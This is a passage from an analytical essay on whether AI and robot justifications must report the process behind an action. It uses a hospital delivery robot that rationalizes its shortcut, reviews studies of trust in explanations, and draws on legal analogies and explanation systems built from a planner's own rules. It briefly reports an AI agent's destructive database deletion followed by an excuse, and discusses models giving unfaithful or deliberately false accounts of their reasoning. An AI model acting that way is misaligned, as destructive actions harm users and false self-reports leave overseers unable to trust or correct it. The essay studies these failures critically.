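| A case for the answer, written afterwards by another model | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| A case for and a case against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0% could easily be chance, and acceptance of right answers rose more. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3% compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation looks more useful because it was associated with better judgements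 of both right and wrong answers, but this result also needs to be confirmed in a larger sample.

Participants in the same experiment also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided cases written afterwards (83.0%, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces). These cases had the least connection to that process, because the model that wrote them had not produced the answers and was simply arguing for them. A trace may be unfaithful too, but the model that answered at least wrote it before answering.

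People who hear only one account are less able to tell that it is false. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) included a model's deliberately false explanations of its reasoning. People trusted these explanations less than the others when they ranked responses against one another. Palod and colleagues report that people who saw the responses one at a time rated both kinds as equally trustworthy. The nurse who asks a robot a question in a corridor also has no other answer to compare.

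People who trust a system more also tend to check it less. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants with more trust in the AI used its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant who distrusted the system wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations are small and don't establish which came first. If trust does reduce checking, a listener who believes one justification becomes slightly less likely to catch the next false one.

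In other experiments, people were less credulous. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations for an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs had won. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations never raised trust, and that participants distrusted a very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation it came with. By contrast, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that trust rose whether the explanation used rules, pictures or ordinary language.

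One possible reason for the disagreement is that some people can compare the explanation with their own opinion or with the system's results. Anyone can have a hunch about a pop song, and people soon notice when a classifier is nearly always wrong. The nurse has no opinion of her own and can't see the results, so her position is closer to that of people judging exam answers they couldn't have worked out themselves.

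### Three ways to be wrong

A listener can excuse a bad decision or condemn a sound one, and how far she should rely on a justification depends partly on which mistake costs more. Let p be the chance that the reason was good, a the cost of excusing a bad decision and b the cost of condemning a sound one. Accepting the justification has the lower expected cost when

p / (1 − p) > a / b

For the robot tied to its decision process, the left side is 95/20, or 4.75, so the nurse should accept its word unless excusing a bad decision would be nearly five times as harmful as condemning a sound one. For the rationalizer, the left side is 95/90, or about 1.06, so the nurse should not accept its word if excusing a bad decision would be even slightly more harmful than that ratio allows. But rejecting all its answers would condemn 95 sound decisions in the example. Neither policy works well, because the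 rationalizer's answers barely help the nurse tell sound decisions from bad ones.

People can also condemn sound decisions because of how they are explained, though this error is less familiar. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people using an image classifier significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In the 2019 study of explanation fidelity, adding any explanation lowered trust in the most accurate classifier. Suppose the hospital robot had crossed the ward for a patient in danger, but explained itself with a line of route costs. The nurse might complain, and the hospital might switch off a behaviour it should keep.

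People may also carry this over into moral judgement. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that users often equated understandable decisions with fair ones. If so, decisions with simple explanations would seem fairer than those that weigh many things at once. The study is preliminary, and the finding needs checking.

A poor explanation is sometimes a useful sign that the answer is wrong. When participants in the exam experiment found a reasoning trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Most of those answers were wrong, so participants were usually right to doubt them. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct. A designer who makes every explanation equally polished removes this warning sign.

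The remaining error is repairing the wrong fault. If the hospital believes the robot, it might exempt urgent deliveries from the rest-hours rule or ask the pharmacy to send urgent medicine earlier. Neither change addresses the low battery, so the robot would still cross the ward with routine supplies. If the hospital chose the exemption, some trips caused by a low battery would no longer count as violations, and the records would improve even though the planner had not changed.

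The Replit deletion carried a similar risk. An engineer who believed the agent's excuse might have changed how the agent handles empty database queries, which would help only if the queries had been the cause. Replit's plan to keep test work away from live data protects customers whatever the cause, so it is a sensible repair when nobody can confirm the agent's account.

### When the listener finds out

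A false justification is evidence about the robot as well as the incident, so discovering one should make a listener trust the robot's later justifications less. If the nurse thinks her robot is equally likely to be either of the two made-up robots, its next justification should raise her belief that it had a good reason from 50% to about 63%. If she then learns from a log that an earlier justification was false, the odds that hers is the rationalizer rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%, because the rationalizer gives false justifications in 90 of 100 bad cases and the other robot in 20. After that, a new justification should raise her belief in a good reason from 50% to only about 55%.

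Real listeners seem to adjust more slowly. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that people's trust in an AI adviser depended mainly on the current explanation. Trust declined gradually as people repeatedly detected misleading explanations, and recovered after a run of honest ones. This recovery is a problem if the agent is a rationalizer. Its justifications are true whenever it happens to have acted on a good reason, so a run of such cases could restore trust even though the agent still produces its answers in the same way.

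Some relevant evidence comes from robots that deceive people through movement. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot playfully tricked people as it handed something over. They enjoyed this more than a straightforward handover and thought the robot more competent, but rated it lower on reliability, ethics, transparency and benevolence. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) also found that moral trust fell after a small humanoid robot violated people's trust, while trust in its performance did not change significantly. The robot's attempt at repair raised trust again, but only 14 people's data were usable. If people react the same way when they discover that a robot's justification was false, hospital staff might still rely on the robot to deliver medicine but no longer believe its explanations for breaking a rule.

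A manufacturer could have the robot admit its errors before anyone discovers them. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 84% of participants reported more trust when the robot admitted its errors. Such self-reports may be unreliable. In Rosenthal and Carter's *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (2020), participants supervised a robot while doing a second task, which let the researchers infer trust from behaviour. An explanation affected this behavioural measure at first, and the effect diminished over several trials, but participants' survey answers did not reflect these changes in trust.

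## Must a justification report the process behind the action?

Suppose the nurse finds the low battery in the robot's log and complains that the robot gave her a false reason. The hospital's operations manager replies that the robot gave a good reason for the shortcut, because the medicine was urgent and getting it to a patient mattered more than some noise in a ward. They agree on the facts but disagree about whether a justification has to report what produced the action or only has to cite good reasons for it. Roboticists and philosophers are divided over this too. Some of those who would support the manager think that motives are irrelevant to justification, while others think that people are no better than machines at reporting theirs.

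### Citing a norm as a claim about the machine

Arnold and colleagues would support the nurse. They object when robots cite norms that do not guide them, because people treat such statements as information about the robot. They argue that when a robot describes its action as following or breaking a guideline, it is making a claim about how it works and how it arrives at its actions.

One of their examples is a robot that is low on power but stays where it is because a child is blocking its charging station. If nobody mentions the child, the robot seems to have failed to recharge. If the robot mentions the child, an onlooker learns that it won't risk hitting a child to get power, and may then let children play near it. If the robot had really stopped because of a jammed wheel, the same explanation would have given the onlooker a dangerous belief, even though the stated reason was admirable.

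In another case, a robot patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and advised people not to litter. When a fight broke out nearby, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to call the police, but the buttons did not call them and the robot continued its patrol. Arnold and colleagues suggest that it could have explained its actual role, or said that only an authorized city official could redirect it. It could also have cited a respectable norm, such as not interfering in private disputes, which would have suggested that it had noticed the fight and decided to stay out of it.

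When a robot explains its purpose, it also implicitly commits itself to what it will do later. The hospital robot falsely implied that it would have gone round if it had been carrying routine supplies, and that is probably the part of its answer that matters most to someone who works in the ward.

Arnold and colleagues distinguish justifications from explanations that refer to norms, which are mainly accurate descriptions of why an action occurred and are not meant to absolve the robot. They want robots to give such explanations, and they worry that asking for justifications would invite people to use moral language to rationalize whatever a robot does. They therefore don't quite claim that every justification must report the process, and the manager could say that the robot offered a justification, to which their standard doesn't apply. But the nurse asked why the robot had come through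 her ward, and it answered in the form of an explanation, so the manufacturer can't make the answer less misleading by calling it a justification.

They set a demanding standard, doubting that a robot should describe itself as "helping" if nothing in its architecture represents helping or the rules for it. A robot trained on examples might help people reliably without any such representation, and it would be odd to forbid its designers to say so. But if the robot said it was helping, it would seem to be giving its own reason for acting, whereas the designers would be describing what it tends to do.

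### Good reasons without motives

Babic and colleagues argue that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to a justification, not an explanation, and that normative reasons are enough to provide it. They first separate trust from understanding. Doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades because they trust the trials and institutions behind it, though scientists still don't fully know how it relieves pain. Understanding can also reduce trust, as it would if a simple, transparent algorithm allocated organs by all the right factors but cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

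Their main analogy is to an appeal court. An American federal appeals court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and reviews whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether her stated reasons are sound. It does not try to find out why she actually decided as she did. The appeal judges may suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor, but they review the opinion she wrote. Different legal arguments can often support the same result, and the judge herself may not know what caused her decision. If she rules that the "navigable waters" in a statute include wetlands, a private wish to protect wetlands makes her interpretation neither more nor less persuasive.

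This view lets people test a justification without access to anyone's mind. If a hospital claims to have treated the sickest patients first during an influenza outbreak, critics can ask whether it did and whether it should have. They might find that it turned away Black patients four times as often because their illness was harder to detect. Babic and colleagues accept that decision makers can invent justifications but argue that having to give one still checks their power, because it commits them to something others can challenge.

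Babic and colleagues apply the idea to a queue of 100 people waiting for kidneys. The 50 Black patients are in their twenties and otherwise healthy, and the 50 White patients are in their fifties and in poor health. An algorithm puts all the White patients first. Tom, a Black patient in 57th place, wants to know why. A list of weights from a tool like LIME would not show him whether his place is fair. He needs an argument about who needs a kidney most, whose transplant is likely to succeed, how many good years each patient would gain, and which considerations should never count. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this queue. If the algorithm had assigned the places at random, they add, one could argue that the queue was acceptable despite its racial pattern, although they think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate organs.

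The random version is a problem for the claim that normative reasons are enough, because the same queue could have come from a fair lottery or from a rule that put White patients first. Only the lottery could be justified, and Tom can't tell which produced the queue without learning something about how the algorithm works. Babic and colleagues allow a justification to draw on the process as well as the outcome, and they mention the conviction that race should never enter into the decision. That conviction limits what may influence a decision, so listing good reasons for the result isn't enough to show that an algorithm complied with it.

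Babic and colleagues also make an exception to the court analogy. Evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant on appeal. They describe this as an extreme case, but a bribed judge can write a flawless opinion, so the bribe wouldn't matter if only the stated reasons counted. It presumably matters because the losing side was entitled to a decision based on the law. Babic and colleagues also concede that a justification is worse to the extent that it misleads. By that standard, the hospital robot's answer is a poor justification because it misled the nurse about the planner.

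Babic and colleagues also doubt that anyone should automate justification, which limits what the manager can do with their argument. The facts on which engineers can train a model don't determine which ethical principle it should follow. Majority opinion doesn't settle this either, since a majority can approve of something as wrong as slavery. They are writing about people who justify what a system did, so their view doesn't clearly cover an agent that justifies its own actions. Nobody thinks the manager is describing the planner when she says that the shortcut was acceptable because the medicine was urgent, but if the robot gives the same reason when asked "why did you do that?", almost everyone will think it is describing the planner.

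Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, make a similar distinction between justifications, which state the norms and values that guide an institution's use of a system, and generated text that merely rationalizes single outputs. Their examples are sheets about software that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. One sheet gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people. Another lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided the development, and they suggest adding a sheet on whether the system meets those principles in use. They want institutions to supply records as well as norms, so that people can hold an institution responsible when the two don't match. So although they advocate justifications, they don't expect good reasons to replace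 the facts about what a system did.

### Whether people do any better

The manager might add that the nurse would never ask a human porter to prove that his stated reason was the real one. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, similarly argue that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, it is enough for her to say that she spent too much last week and is saving for a home. She doesn't have to describe her brain states. Judges also get latitude. A judge may settle on the outcome she thinks fair and then search the precedents for support, and appeal courts seldom overturn her view of which witnesses to believe. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

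The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) thinks the evidence suggests that people infer the reasons for their behaviour afterwards, and shape those reasons to win acceptance, protect their self-esteem and guide what they do next. He therefore considers it unfair to fault machines for being unable to look inward and see what caused their behaviour, an ability people assume they have themselves.

Much of this evidence goes back to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers favoured those further to the right, with shares of 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

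Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 by asking people to defend choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the count included people who said later that they had suspected something. One man explained that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. The researchers call this choice blindness.

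Buckner also cites patients whose brain hemispheres were surgically disconnected, usually to control seizures. When researchers show only the right hemisphere an instruction to walk, the patient gets up. The left hemisphere, which handles most language but never received the instruction, then supplies a reason, such as wanting a Coke from the kitchen. The hospital robot has a similar arrangement, in which one component chooses the route and another explains it without access to that choice.

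These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in what they did, but not how often this happens in ordinary life. The stockings were identical, so there was no good reason to prefer any of them, and the photograph experiment used a trick that people rarely encounter. A porter who carries urgent medicine through a closed ward has probably thought about the medicine. The experiments that planted hints for language models have the same limitation.

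In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill sets out the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues in two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. People may put up with opaque human porters because they have no alternative, but a hospital can choose which robot to buy. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh identify two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. Even Zerilli and colleagues allow a higher standard if AI becomes far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Buckner also says there may be good reasons to demand more of machines, and claims only to be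 making the comparison fair.

Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that nobody can punish an algorithm for its mistakes. They reply that people need penalties because their motives can lead them astray, and machines have no such motives. This reply was reasonable for credit scoring in 2018, but it fits language models less well. Training a model on listeners' approval can favour a pleasing account over a true one, much as an incentive would.

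The comparison with people does little to defend the hospital robot. It was meant for systems whose workings nobody can follow, but the robot's planner can be followed, since the nurse found the low battery in a log. The robot misreported its reason because nobody had connected its planner to the component that talks. Fixing that is far easier than improving a human porter's self-knowledge.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

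Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people confabulate but denies that this makes them as opaque as machines. He argues that when people give a reason, they both describe themselves and commit to thinking and acting as someone with that reason would, and others criticize them if they don't. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant for lack of experience, then hires someone equally inexperienced the next day. Her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency rather than simply conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. Because she expects this, she has a motive to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave.

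Follow-up studies of choice blindness support him. When participants later chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In a study of political opinions, Strandberg and colleagues told participants that they had given the opposite of their real answer about a policy. Many accepted this and explained the opinion. The change in their views was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons, so an explanation that was false when they gave it had become more or less true.

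Peters argues that this correction is missing when a separate program, such as LIME, explains a complex model. Suppose a model predicts which prisoners will reoffend partly from their ethnicity, and the explanation program instead cites age, which is correlated with ethnicity. The explanation will predict the model's outputs fairly well, but it will stay wrong until a programmer notices, because the explanation program cannot change the model to match. Peters thinks people who hear reasons from such a system will trust it partly because they assume, without noticing, that it will act in line with those reasons.

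He holds that people frequently live up to their stated reasons, though he admits that weakness of will can prevent this and that he knew of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict decisions. His evidence that people are generally reliable is that accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare. This is weak evidence, because others seldom see enough of a person's decisions to compare them. The follow-up studies also concern what people do after giving a reason, which doesn't make the original account true. If a participant goes on choosing the woman with earrings, their account of the first choice is still false, because they chose someone else that time.

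Peters was writing about explanation programs with no influence on the systems they explain. An agent built on a language model can be different, because its justification stays in the text from which it chooses its next action. If c is the conversation up to the first action a, q the user's question, e the agent's account and s the new situation, the model draws its next action a′ from

p(a′ | c, a, q, e, s)

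The account e is now one of the agent's inputs, so it can affect what the agent does next. An agent that saves notes between sessions can carry the account into later ones, and developers who train a model on its own past statements may build those statements into how it behaves. Current agents can therefore have the feedback that Peters found missing.

It is unclear whether this works. In Young's experiments, a note that a model had chosen a particular answer before sometimes changed its answer, but much less often than a leaked answer key did. Yang and colleagues found that models' stated opinions poorly predicted what they said they would do. In the tests at Li Auto, a driving model's written reasoning strongly affected its commands but hardly affected its path. None of these researchers tested whether an agent that has justified one action then acts on the stated reason in a new case.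 A test could have the agent justify its action in only half the runs, then give it a situation in which the stated reason and the original cause favour different actions.

Even if an agent followed its earlier statements, its commitment would be more fragile than a person's. It would lapse when someone cleared the agent's memory, and a second copy would not share it. The hospital robot's talking component could store every justification it gave without affecting the planner.

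It might also be unwise for the manufacturer to change the planner so that it acts on the reason the robot gave the nurse.

| Battery | Delivery | Planner as built | Planner that follows the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Urgent | Enters the ward | Enters the ward |
| Low | Routine | Enters the ward | Goes round |
| Charged | Urgent | Goes round | Enters the ward |
| Charged | Routine | Goes round | Goes round |

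The robot would stop disturbing the ward with routine supplies, which the nurse would welcome. But it would start crossing the ward with urgent medicine even when its battery was full. Nobody at the hospital had decided to exempt urgent deliveries from the rest-hours rule. The exemption would come from a reason that a language component generated only to answer a question.

### What American courts ask of agencies

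Courts reviewing government agencies follow a different rule from the one in the appeal-court analogy. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganizing under the Commission's supervision. The Commission relied on principles of fairness drawn from earlier court decisions, but the Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order on other grounds. The Court refused to consider whether those grounds would have been good enough, because it would judge the order only on the grounds the Commission had relied on when it acted.

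The Court explained that an appeals court can uphold a lower court's judgment that is right for the wrong reason, because it can work out the law for itself. It could not do the same for the Commission, because Congress had left the choice of policy to the Commission. The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result with new reasoning based on its own experience, and won when the case came back in 1947. The good reasons had existed all along, but the Court accepted them only once the Commission had based its decision on them.

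Which of these models fits the hospital robot depends on what the hospital asked it to do. If the hospital has a rule that urgent medicine always takes priority, anyone can check whether the trip complied with it, and how the planner chose the trip matters no more than how a judge reached a ruling. The hospital may instead have relied on the robot to weigh urgency against patients' sleep, which the robot never did. The manager can weigh them now and approve the trip, but she shouldn't credit the robot with a decision she made after the event.

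*Chenery* concerns the grounds that agencies put on record, so it does not require them to disclose their private motives. But in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent a decision back, by five votes to four, because it concluded that the stated reason was contrived. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The records showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had gone looking for a department to request it. The Court accepted that he had the discretion to add the question and that the evidence before him could support it. It also confirmed that courts should not normally inquire into officials' thinking, or reject a stated reason just because there were others. Justice Thomas objected that the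 Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason.

Under American law, as for Babic and colleagues, motives therefore usually don't matter, but the exception is larger than their bribe example suggests. The hospital robot would fail both tests, since it gave its reason only afterwards and the log contains a different one. The comparison is limited, because courts also avoid examining motives out of respect for other branches of government and because questioning officials about their thinking is intrusive. Neither concern applies to an engineer who reads a planner's log.

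### What the nurse and the manager each need to know

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several questions about the shortcut as one. The manager wants to know whether the trip was acceptable, so she can mostly ignore the battery. She needs to know how urgent the medicine was, how many patients the robot woke and how much longer the other route would have taken. The motivating reason matters to her question only when the norm restricts what may influence a decision, as the norm against using race in the kidney queue does. The rest-hours rule is about noise, so it probably isn't that kind of norm.

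To assign blame, the nurse needs to know whether the robot broke the rule for a patient's sake or never had the rule. If it broke the rule, she can weigh its reasons. If it never had the rule, she can look for whoever should have prevented the trip. The manager's verdict doesn't settle this, because even if the trip was acceptable, somebody may have left the rest hours out of the planner and been lucky that the robot was carrying urgent medicine that night. Listeners who think that only people can be blamed also need the motivating reason, because it helps them work out which people to ask.

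The nurse also wants to know what the robot will do next, and here the stated reason can be worse than useless. Suppose that one delivery in five is urgent, that the battery is low on one trip in ten, and that the two are unrelated. If she expects the robot to enter the ward on urgent deliveries and only then, she will be right when the delivery is urgent and the battery is low, and when neither is the case:

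0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

She would be right 90% of the time if she assumed that the robot never came in. In a later paper that Peters quotes, John Zerilli proposed that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict a system's outputs much better than chance. The robot's answer fails even this test, because knowing how urgent a delivery is doesn't help anyone predict its route. The false explanation that cites prisoners' age might pass, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records.

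The nurse could predict the robot if she knew that it takes the shortcut when its battery is low. She could learn this from the log or by watching enough trips, without understanding the planner's calculations. So none of these questions requires a full account of the computation, which is the strongest demand for transparency.

The manager can therefore defend the trip without mentioning the battery, because she is only claiming that it was acceptable. But if someone asks the robot why it came through the ward, its answer has to mention the battery. It could truthfully say that it took the shortcut because its battery was low, and add that the trip may still have been acceptable because the medicine was urgent. To give that answer, the component that writes the robot's sentences would need information about what the planner did.

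## Building the justification out of the decision itself

The most direct way to make a robot's answer reflect what its planner did is to generate the answer from the planner's own rules. Daniel Kasenberg, Thomas Arnold, Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues at Tufts University built a system that uses the same norms to choose a robot's actions and to generate its answers. A designer writes the norms in a formal language, and the planner looks for the actions that break them least. When someone asks why the robot did something, the system uses the norms to compare what the robot did with what it could have done instead.

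### Two rules for a shopping trip

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the system with a simulated shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot's owner wants both, but the robot has only enough money for one. It can pick up an item, put it down, buy it or leave, and nothing physically stops it from leaving without paying.

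The designer writes the robot's rules in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added symbols for time. F before a statement means that the statement is true now or will be true at some later point. G means that it is true now and will stay true. With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ∀x for "for every item x", Arnold and colleagues, who call the example ShopWorld, write the two rules as

∀x. F(holding(x) ∧ leftStore)

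∀x. G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)

The upper rule requires that, for every item, the robot at some point has left the store and is holding that item. In practice, this means leaving with as many items as possible. The lower rule forbids the robot from ever being outside the store with an item it has not bought.

In standard logic, a rule about every item holds or fails as a whole, so a robot that couldn't get both items would have no reason to get one. The Tufts system instead counts the items for which a rule fails. It also gives each rule a priority and a weight. A single violation of a higher-priority rule outweighs any number of violations of a lower-priority one. In Arnold and colleagues' example, killing a party guest would not be justified by avoiding any number of forgotten names. When rules have the same priority, the planner multiplies each rule's violation count by its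 weight and adds the results.

In ShopWorld, the ban on theft has the higher priority. The robot's main options compare as follows.

| What the robot could do | Items stolen (higher priority) | Items left behind (lower priority) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy one item | 0 | 1 |
| Steal one item | 1 | 1 |
| Buy one item and steal the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both items | 2 | 0 |

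The planner compares thefts before anything else, which rules out the last three options. Buying one item leaves fewer items behind than buying nothing, so the robot buys one. The weights are both 1 and don't affect the choice, because the priorities differ. If the rules had the same priority, buying one item would carry a penalty of 1, and so would buying one and stealing the other, so the planner would have no reason to avoid stealing. In this example, the robot avoids stealing mainly because of the priorities, which a person chose.

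### Asking the planner why

Someone who asks "why did you buy the glasses?" assumes that the robot bought them. The system checks such assumptions against what the robot did. If someone asks why it didn't buy anything, the assumption is false and the robot replies, "I bought the glasses." If the assumption is true, the system looks for a course of action that would have made it false. No such course exists when someone asks why the robot didn't buy everything, so the robot replies, "It was impossible for me to buy everything." It can't add that it lacked the money, because the system doesn't yet work out why something is impossible.

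When there are alternatives, the system finds the one that breaks the rules least and compares it with what the robot did. This comparison is enough to show whether any alternative would have been better. Let c(t) be how badly a course of action t breaks the rules, t₀ what the robot did, and t₁ the best alternative. Every other alternative t has c(t) ≥ c(t₁), so if c(t₁) ≥ c(t₀), none of them would have been better. If someone asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, it says that it could have, "but that would have broken more important rules". In reply to follow-up questions, it explains that it would have picked up both items, paid only for the watch and left with glasses it hadn't bought, which is worse than leaving without the watch.

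The answer about the glasses is more unusual. The planner picked the glasses arbitrarily, since buying the watch would have been just as good. The robot says it could have avoided buying them "and that would not have broken more important rules". Unlike the shoppers who gave reasons for choosing among identical stockings, the robot reports that its rules didn't favour either item.

The hospital robot could work this way if someone wrote down its rules. Suppose these are, from most to least important, never to run out of power in a corridor, to deliver urgent medicine within ten minutes, and to stay out of closed wards. If the nurse asked why it had come through a closed ward with routine supplies, it would say that going round would have broken the more important rule about power. It couldn't cite urgency, because the rule about urgent medicine doesn't apply to routine supplies.

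With urgent medicine on board, going round might break both of the more important rules. Kasenberg and colleagues' system lists only enough violations to show that the alternative was worse, so the robot might mention the medicine and leave out the battery. This explanation would be true, but the nurse would again expect the robot to go round when carrying routine supplies. She could find out more by telling it to suppose it had no rule about urgent medicine and asking what it would have done. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019) describes how the system handles such suppositions and how users can add or remove rules by speaking to it.

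### What the guarantee depends on

These answers are faithful by construction because the system derives them from the same rules and priorities it used to choose the action. It makes the comparison only when someone asks, so its account is post hoc, but it is not a rationalization.

The guarantee fails if the planner didn't find the best plan. Kasenberg and colleagues assume that it did, so their system can't explain a choice when an alternative would have been better, as could happen if the planner ran out of time and settled for a poor plan. They also assume that each action has one certain result, which the robot knows in advance, and that the robot can observe everything relevant. Suppose the watch slips from the robot's gripper and rolls under a shelf. The slip explains why the robot left without the watch, but an explanation that only compares rules would leave it out.

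One of Arnold and colleagues' dialogues shows another weakness. After the robot's trip, a user tells it that it must not leave the store. When the user then asks which rules it broke, the robot includes leaving the store, although that rule didn't exist when it acted. The admission is harmless, but the system evidently answers from its current rules. If someone changed the rules between an action and a question about it, the robot could justify the action with a rule that played no part in the decision. Storing a dated copy of the rules with each decision would prevent this.

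A designer also writes an English phrase for each symbol, such as "I am holding x" for holding(x). If bought(x) recorded only that the robot had stood at the till with an item, the robot would say it had bought things it had stolen, and those statements would match its records. The planner can follow more complicated rules than the system can put into words. The system can express only rules that apply a single "always" or "at some point" to a set of conditions joined by "and", and users have to phrase their questions in set forms.

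Kasenberg and colleagues tested the wording on 89 people, who each read five short transcripts. Some read the system's English, some read answers containing nearly raw formulas, and some read vague answers such as "The alternative was impossible." Those who read the system's English agreed more strongly that they understood what the robot meant and how it made decisions. They also trusted it to follow norms more than readers of the formulas did. Their trust was not significantly higher than that of people who read the vague answers (p = 0.06), although Kasenberg and colleagues count this hypothesis as confirmed. The robot made its decisions the same way in every version, so the differences in ratings come from the wording. The study measured whether people felt they understood the robot, but did not test whether they could predict what it would do.

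### Handing the wording to a language model

A language model could make such answers easier to read, but it might change the reasons while rephrasing them. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent this, in which a formal system supplies the content. A robot arm helps a person inspect trays of 12 computer-drive cases and leaves any case it is unsure about for the person to check. A knowledge base records how long each run of the task took, how many inspections it needed and how often the robot was unsure. An ontology, a formal vocabulary for kinds of things and the relations between them, organizes these records. Logical rules infer which runs were faster, took less effort or were more typical. A program then writes a stilted comparison of two runs, and a language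 model rewrites it, with instructions to make it shorter and simpler but keep the meaning.

The researchers recorded 18 runs, which gave 153 pairs to compare. The most detailed comparisons shrank from an average of 1,789 words to 132, and their score on a standard readability formula rose from 48 to 85. As evidence that the meaning survived, the researchers report a similarity score of 0.79 out of 1, based on counts of the words the two texts share. This score ignores word order, so it can't detect a reversed claim. For example, "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would get a perfect 1. The researchers read through the explanations for major oddities, but they don't report checking each claim against the knowledge base, and they ran no user study.

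The robot could give a false reason even if the language model made no mistakes, because the explanations compare the results of two runs but don't show why the robot did the task as it did. In the experiment, the runs differed because the researchers changed how confident the robot had to be and the order in which the person worked. If someone asked the robot why it had done the job that way, and it replied that this plan was faster and cheaper, the reply might be a rationalization even if it was accurate.

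### A robot in an entrance hall

In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà left a robot in the entrance hall of a university building for 32 hours over four days, where it tried to get people to talk to it. For each person in view, the robot multiplied its confidence that it had detected them correctly by a score for how engaged they seemed, based on their distance and whether they were looking at it. It greeted the person with the highest result if that passed a threshold. Otherwise, it greeted nobody in particular.

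To explain a choice, the robot's software uses a causal model of how each factor influences the others and the decision. It changes one factor at a time and looks for a threshold past which the choice would change. If the robot would have greeted Person A at any distance under 3 metres but not from further away, it can cite the distance. The researchers wrote the phrases that express these results, so no language model is involved.

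Each reason therefore passes a counterfactual test before the robot gives it, but the test uses only the causal model. If an engineer changed how the robot scored engagement and forgot to update the model, the robot would give false reasons. When several factors pass the test, the software picks one at random. A developer could make it pick the most flattering one instead. The reasons it gave would still be true, but they would steer people away from the other factors.

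After hearing from the robot, 92 visitors predicted what it would do if another person were present. They scored 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". The average score was 0.06 for visitors who had heard no reason, 0.23 for those who had heard a reason, and 0.03 for those who had heard both a reason and what the robot would have done otherwise. Love and colleagues conclude from a regression that reasons helped and that the extra statement cancelled the benefit. But each group had only about 30 people and their scores varied widely, so chance could easily produce differences this large.

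They suggest that the extra statement may have misled people about the robot's intentions. A visitor who hears that the robot would have greeted Person C if C had seemed more engaged might conclude that it had wanted to talk to C all along. She would then misunderstand the robot's reason, even though the statement was true of its program. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) outlines causal methods for explaining sequences of decisions and a robot's beliefs, where such misunderstandings may be harder to avoid.

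### Questioning a simulator

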